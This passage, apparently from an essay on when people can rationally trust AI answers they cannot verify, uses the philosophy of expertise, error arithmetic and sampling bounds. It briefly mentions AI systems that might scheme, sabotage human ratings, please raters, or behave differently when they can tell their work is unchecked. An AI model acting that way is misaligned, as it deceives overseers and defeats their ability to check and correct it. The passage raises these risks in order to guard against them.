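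The blog post's most cautious proposal is to use weak-to-strong generalization for a second opinion. Developers would train their main model with scalable oversight, then have a separate model trained on human labels evaluate its answers. If the two disagree about whether a proof is sound, at least one of them is wrong, and a specialist can check that proof first. Even if they agree, both may have learned the same human mistake.

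## Grounds for trusting an AI without judging its answers

When two models agree about a proof that the mathematician cannot judge, she still needs a reason to trust either of them. People have the same problem with human experts. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim and perhaps never could, and who cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig is in this position with relativity, because he lacks the mathematics to read the books and articles that support it. He argues that believing the expert can still be rational, because the layperson can have good reasons, based on the expert's competence and not on the claim itself, to think that the expert has good reasons for the claim.

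Hardwig even holds that refusing to think for oneself is sometimes rational. A patient whose doctors disagree should not read a little about her illness and make her own diagnosis. This fits strategy-graded reliance, since the patient defers to whoever is likely to do better.

AI is a harder case than a human expert in two ways. First, a layperson can ask a second expert about the first, but Hardwig points out that this only lengthens the chain of trust, which must end with someone who has the evidence. If a specialist vouches for a colleague's theorem, somebody has normally read the proof. If an AI proves a theorem and nobody has read the proof, the chain ends with the AI. Second, Hardwig identifies experts by their long and systematic inquiry, which he thinks outsiders can often recognize. Years of study are good evidence of a person's expertise because we know roughly what study does for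 people, but we know much less about what a given amount of training does for a model.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A novice can look for all five when deciding whether to trust an AI, but some are weaker evidence about an AI than about a person, and one may be stronger.

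Arguments are hard for a novice to use because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. She can still compare how the experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other never answers, this is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is almost no evidence. Comparing rebuttals is more promising, and the debate experiments described earlier depend on it, but it requires an opponent who is trying to win. An AI that defends its answer against the mathematician's weak objections will look superior even if the answer is wrong.

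### When agreement adds evidence

A novice might expect ten experts who agree to be more credible than one. Goldman shows that this depends on how they came to agree. Let H be the claim that a proof is sound, and let X and Y stand for two judges each approving it. The strength of their combined evidence is the likelihood ratio

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

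The first factor is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is a guru's follower who approves whatever X approves, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y adds nothing. A judge who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if he is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 questions and both are wrong on 1, so an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If the second model repeats 7 of the first one's 10 errors, both are right on 87 questions and both are wrong on 7. An answer they agree on is then right only 92.6% of the time, compared with 90% from asking one model.

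An overlap of that size seems realistic. In the 2026 follow-up by Shi and colleagues, at least one of Sonnet and Gemini was right on 74.9% of the held-out questions, so both were wrong on 25.1%. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the full set. If the held-out questions were about equally hard for Sonnet, Gemini was also wrong on roughly 72% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. This is an estimate for one pair of models. Some of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for everyone or have mistakes in their answer keys, but a user who sees two models agree cannot tell those causes apart.

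Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add support for the first expert's conclusion. The second expert may reach it by a separate route, as when two laboratories run different experiments, or may study the first expert's reasons, consider objections the first never thought of, and find that they fail. Similarly, a second model could solve the geometry problem without seeing the first model's answer, or search the first model's proof for gaps. Neither procedure guarantees independence, because both models may have learned the same false lemma from the same textbook.

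Running the same model several times can reveal some of its mistakes, but not those it makes every time. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, disagreement among runs was a useful warning sign, but more than half of the AI's errors were on sentences where most of its runs agreed.

### Credentials and interests

Third-party appraisals include degrees and professional licences. Goldman treats these credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them have judged that the candidate knows the field's methods and basic facts. Credentials can mislead when a whole profession overrates itself. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of mental health professionals, which cast serious doubt on their expertise despite their many credentials.

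An AI's credentials are its benchmark scores and the reports of outside evaluators, which cover only tasks that the evaluators could grade. Generalizing from an AI's exam results is also riskier than generalizing from a person's. Someone who passes a hard geometry exam can usually solve similar problems. Jain and colleagues describe the abilities of current AI as "jagged" and point out that a model may outperform people in a field overall but do unexpectedly worse than them on certain problems. Goldman also thinks it plausible that people trained by proven experts have similar expertise. It would be rash to assume that a new version of a model has the proven abilities of the previous one, since an update can make it worse at some tasks while improving it at others.

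A novice can often easily find evidence about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers have a similar interest in favourable reports about their models, so a buyer should give more weight to tests that the developer did not run or pay for.

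The model itself is harder to assess. It has no financial interests to declare, but its training may have given it tendencies that distort its answers. Jain and colleagues warn that when people cannot judge answers well, their feedback may reward answers that merely look good. They also worry that future systems could scheme and sabotage the ratings people use to supervise them. People can do this too, they add, but institutions have far more experience guarding against dishonest people. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field the most troublesome kind, because a novice then cannot rely on other experts to correct it. If most developers train their models on human ratings, a tendency to please the rater could affect all of those models.

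### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, but if she cannot judge claims in the field, how can she tell how often the expert was right? He answers that she can sometimes check a claim later even if she cannot check it now. In his example, only someone with special knowledge could say in 2000 whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who has no idea how to repair an air conditioner can see that it works again.

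A long record of such successes is unlikely to be luck, especially when there were many possible answers. For example, a doctor who repeatedly picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands is probably not guessing.

Evidence of past accuracy carries over to AI particularly well. Goldman notes that a juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. But testers can give a model thousands of new questions in an afternoon, then give its competitors the same questions. They can also run its code, check its proofs in Lean, or wait to see whether its forecasts come true. Each method requires somebody to learn the right answer at some point, though that may be long after the AI has given its own.

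### Should the AI's judgement replace one's own?

Even if the record is good, the mathematician must still decide what to do with her own opinion of the proof. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) sets out a strong view modeled on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. According to her pre-emption thesis, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the question instead of being added to them. On this view, a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out herself.

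The calculations in earlier sections support something close to discarding an overseer's doubts about a much more accurate AI, since she usually lost correct answers by acting on them. But weighing her doubts together with the AI's record would often lead to the same decision as discarding them. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the odds in favour of its answer are 99 to 1. A doubt that is twice as likely to arise when the AI is wrong as when it is right lowers them to 49.5 to 1, or about 98%. She should accept the answer whether or not she counts the doubt, unless she needs more than 98% certainty.

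The two views have different implications when her own reasons are strong. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects that pre-emption gives problematic results, especially where the layperson and the authority already agree. If the mathematician has proved a lemma herself and the AI then confirms it, pre-emption would require her to set her proof aside and believe the lemma only because the AI confirmed it. She would lose a good reason for her belief and gain nothing. If she later learned that the AI was unreliable, she would have no grounds left for believing the lemma.

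A defender of pre-emption also has to explain when a person should stop deferring. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) discusses a doctor who has always given sensible advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Jäger reports Thomas Grundmann's proposal that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the field. They may notice that other authorities disagree, that the claim involves a logical mistake, or that it implies something false in another discipline. The mathematician is well placed to notice the last two, since she knows logic and may recognize a false consequence in her own branch.

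*To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that people should neither always add their own reasons to an authority's nor always replace their own with the authority's. This seems right, because the best policy depends on whether the person has information that the authority has not already used. The emergency-room doctors had seen the patients, so they had such information and would have lost something by discarding it. The mathematician's vague feeling that a proof is too short probably adds very little.

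It is less clear that an AI can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski writes about people who have beliefs. Jäger notes that we also attribute authority to theories, traditions and instruments, but he suggests that the authority of people is more fundamental because people produce these things. He also describes a dispute about what happens when one person tells another something. On one account, the speaker's words are evidence, like a thermometer reading. On another, the speaker gives an assurance and takes on the burden of justifying it. An AI's answer can clearly be evidence, but it is doubtful that it can be an assurance, because the AI cannot be held to account if the answer is wrong. A company that stands behind the answer might be. The first account is enough for judging how likely the answer is to be right.

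### Trusting a process

Ferrario and colleagues defend complementarity using computational reliabilism, which extends Goldman's 1986 theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The extended theory does not require the AI to have beliefs. Justification depends on whether the process usually works on a given kind of task, so a person can be justified in accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong.

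How does anyone find out that a process is reliable? Ferrario and colleagues describe three families of evidence:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, typical errors, results for different groups of people, and how well the system copes when the cases change.
- Scientific fit covers whether the task is well defined, whether the inputs are relevant to it, and whether anyone has tested the system under the conditions in which people will use it.
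- Social practices include training for users, incident reports, audits, records of which version was in use, and clear responsibility for the outcome.

No single indicator is enough, and one that once seemed convincing can become less so as methods improve. A mathematics journal could combine several indicators for AI proofs by recording whether specialists found errors in past proofs, having a specialist check the definitions in each new theorem, and noting which model wrote each proof. Readers would then have a reason to trust the next proof even if they could not understand it.

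But good procedures cannot make up for a missing record of accuracy, because people can only report incidents they notice. If nobody can recognize a flawed proof, the journal's incident log will stay empty whether the AI makes no mistakes or hundreds.

It is also unclear which process produced a given answer. If a model's proofs are correct 99% of the time overall, 95% of the time in algebraic geometry, and 70% of the time when they are longer than 50 pages, then a 60-page proof in algebraic geometry belongs to all three groups, and each rate would justify a different level of trust. The narrowest group with enough checked cases is usually the best guide, but the groups that matter most for hard problems will often have very few checked cases.

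### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose specialists check 300 of the AI's answers and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because an AI that errs occasionally can get through 300 cases by luck. If its error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An AI with an error rate of 1% would answer all 300 cases correctly with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An AI that is wrong at least 1% of the time would pass such a test less than one time in twenty, which is what it means to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. To lower it to 0.1%, specialists would have to check about 3,000 answers without finding an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

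Checking 300 answers would take specialists 900 working days at three days per geometry problem. They must also catch every error. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in the 300 answers shows only that the AI's error rate is below about 2%.

The limit applies only to the population from which the 300 cases came. If specialists drew them at random from all the geometry problems that the AI answered last year, it covers those problems and others like them. It does not cover next year's model, problems in number theory, or any kind of problem that could not be selected because nobody could check it. Suppose such uncheckable problems make up a tenth of the AI's work. The error rate on the other nine-tenths is below 1%, but on that tenth it could be as high as 100%. The limit on the AI's overall error rate then rises from 1% to nearly 11%.

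There are several reasons to expect more errors on the tasks that nobody can check:

- They tend to be harder. People can often check a problem because it is short or because they know how to solve it.
- Developers can train a model most directly on tasks they can grade, so it has had more correction there.
- A capable model may be able to tell when people can check its work and behave differently when they cannot.

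Some of the results in OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts had a formal proof in Lean. These results are not a representative sample of the rest, because a result with a mistake in its proof would be less likely to pass Lean's checks. The lack of a formal proof may even be a slight sign of a mistake, though some areas of mathematics are harder to formalize.

This problem is much smaller when answers are expensive but not impossible to check. A company can let the AI answer all its problems, then select some answers at random and pay specialists as much as necessary to check them. The sample then includes hard problems in roughly their true proportion, and the model had no information about which answers would be checked. Another method, as in Goldman's eclipse example, is to wait until the correct answers become known.

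For tasks that nobody can check even at great expense, the only option is to extrapolate from tasks that people can check. Researchers could sort those tasks by how long they take to check and see whether errors become more common as that time increases. If the AI is wrong on 0.5% of tasks that take an hour to check, 2% of those that take a day and 8% of those that take a week, they should expect an even higher rate on tasks that nobody can check. If the rate stays at 0.5%, that is encouraging, but it could still rise at the point where tasks can no longer be checked.

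### People as the standard for their own preferences

People seem to have authority on questions about what they want, even if the AI is more capable than they are. Jain and colleagues argue that human preferences define a set of cases on which people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. They expect AI to become good at predicting what people want but doubt that it could do so in completely new situations without consulting them. They also note that human values keep changing, so a model's knowledge of them can go out of date.

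The claim is plausible for what people want, but it does not extend to how they can get it. Suppose a town wants to reduce flooding, and an AI proposes building an embankment that would close a popular riverside path. The residents' judgment settles whether they would give up the path for safer homes, but not whether the embankment would hold in a severe storm. They may all approve of the plan because they wrongly believe it will work.

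People's ratings of an AI's answers usually mix their preferences with their beliefs about facts. Someone who prefers one medical answer to another may like its tone, or may think it is more likely to be true. She is the authority on which tone she likes, but her view of the medicine is only an opinion. If developers treat the whole rating as a preference, they give her mistakes about medicine the same authority as her tastes. They could instead ask her which outcomes she would choose and use other sources to find out which treatments lead to them.

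People's authority is limited even when it comes to preferences. One rater's tastes don't set the standard for everyone else. People may also change their minds once they understand an option better or have lived with it, and the AI's description of the options may have influenced their choice. A hurried rating therefore may not reflect what a person wants, and a model might sometimes predict her considered view better than the rating does. Her considered view would still determine whether the prediction was right. So people can keep the final say over goals even when they cannot follow the means, but this does not help the mathematician with her proof.

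### Which decisions the evidence supports

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can override a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people watch many outputs and then retrain the system or redesign how others use it. It also describes compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The distinction matters here because an overseer may be deciding whether to accept one answer, whether to accept such answers as a general policy, or which tasks to give the AI, and most grounds for trust bear on only some of these decisions.

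| Ground for trust | Decision it mainly supports | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's arguments | Accepting one answer | A capable opponent who has tried to refute them |
| Agreement between models | Accepting one answer | A measurement of how often the models are wrong together |
| Appraisals by third parties | Adopting a policy | Evaluators who could grade similar tasks |
| Interests and biases | Limiting the tasks | Knowledge of who gains from which answer |
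| Track record | Adopting a policy | Checked cases drawn from the same population |
| Safeguards around the process | Keeping or ending a policy | Some way for errors to come to light |
| People's own preferences | Choosing the goals and limiting the tasks | People who understand the options |

A policy of accepting the AI's geometry proofs commits the mathematician to accepting the one on her desk. But the record supporting the policy gives her no information that distinguishes that proof from others of the same kind.

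A user deciding which tasks to give the AI also has to consider what an error would cost. Suppose using the AI instead of a specialist saves $5,000 per problem, and the specialist would have made no mistakes. If the AI's error rate is at most 1%, using it pays whenever a wrong answer would cost less than $500,000, which is the saving divided by the error rate. On problems where nobody can check the AI, she doesn't know an upper limit on its error rate. If she cautiously assumes it is wrong half the time, she should use it only where a mistake would cost less than $10,000.
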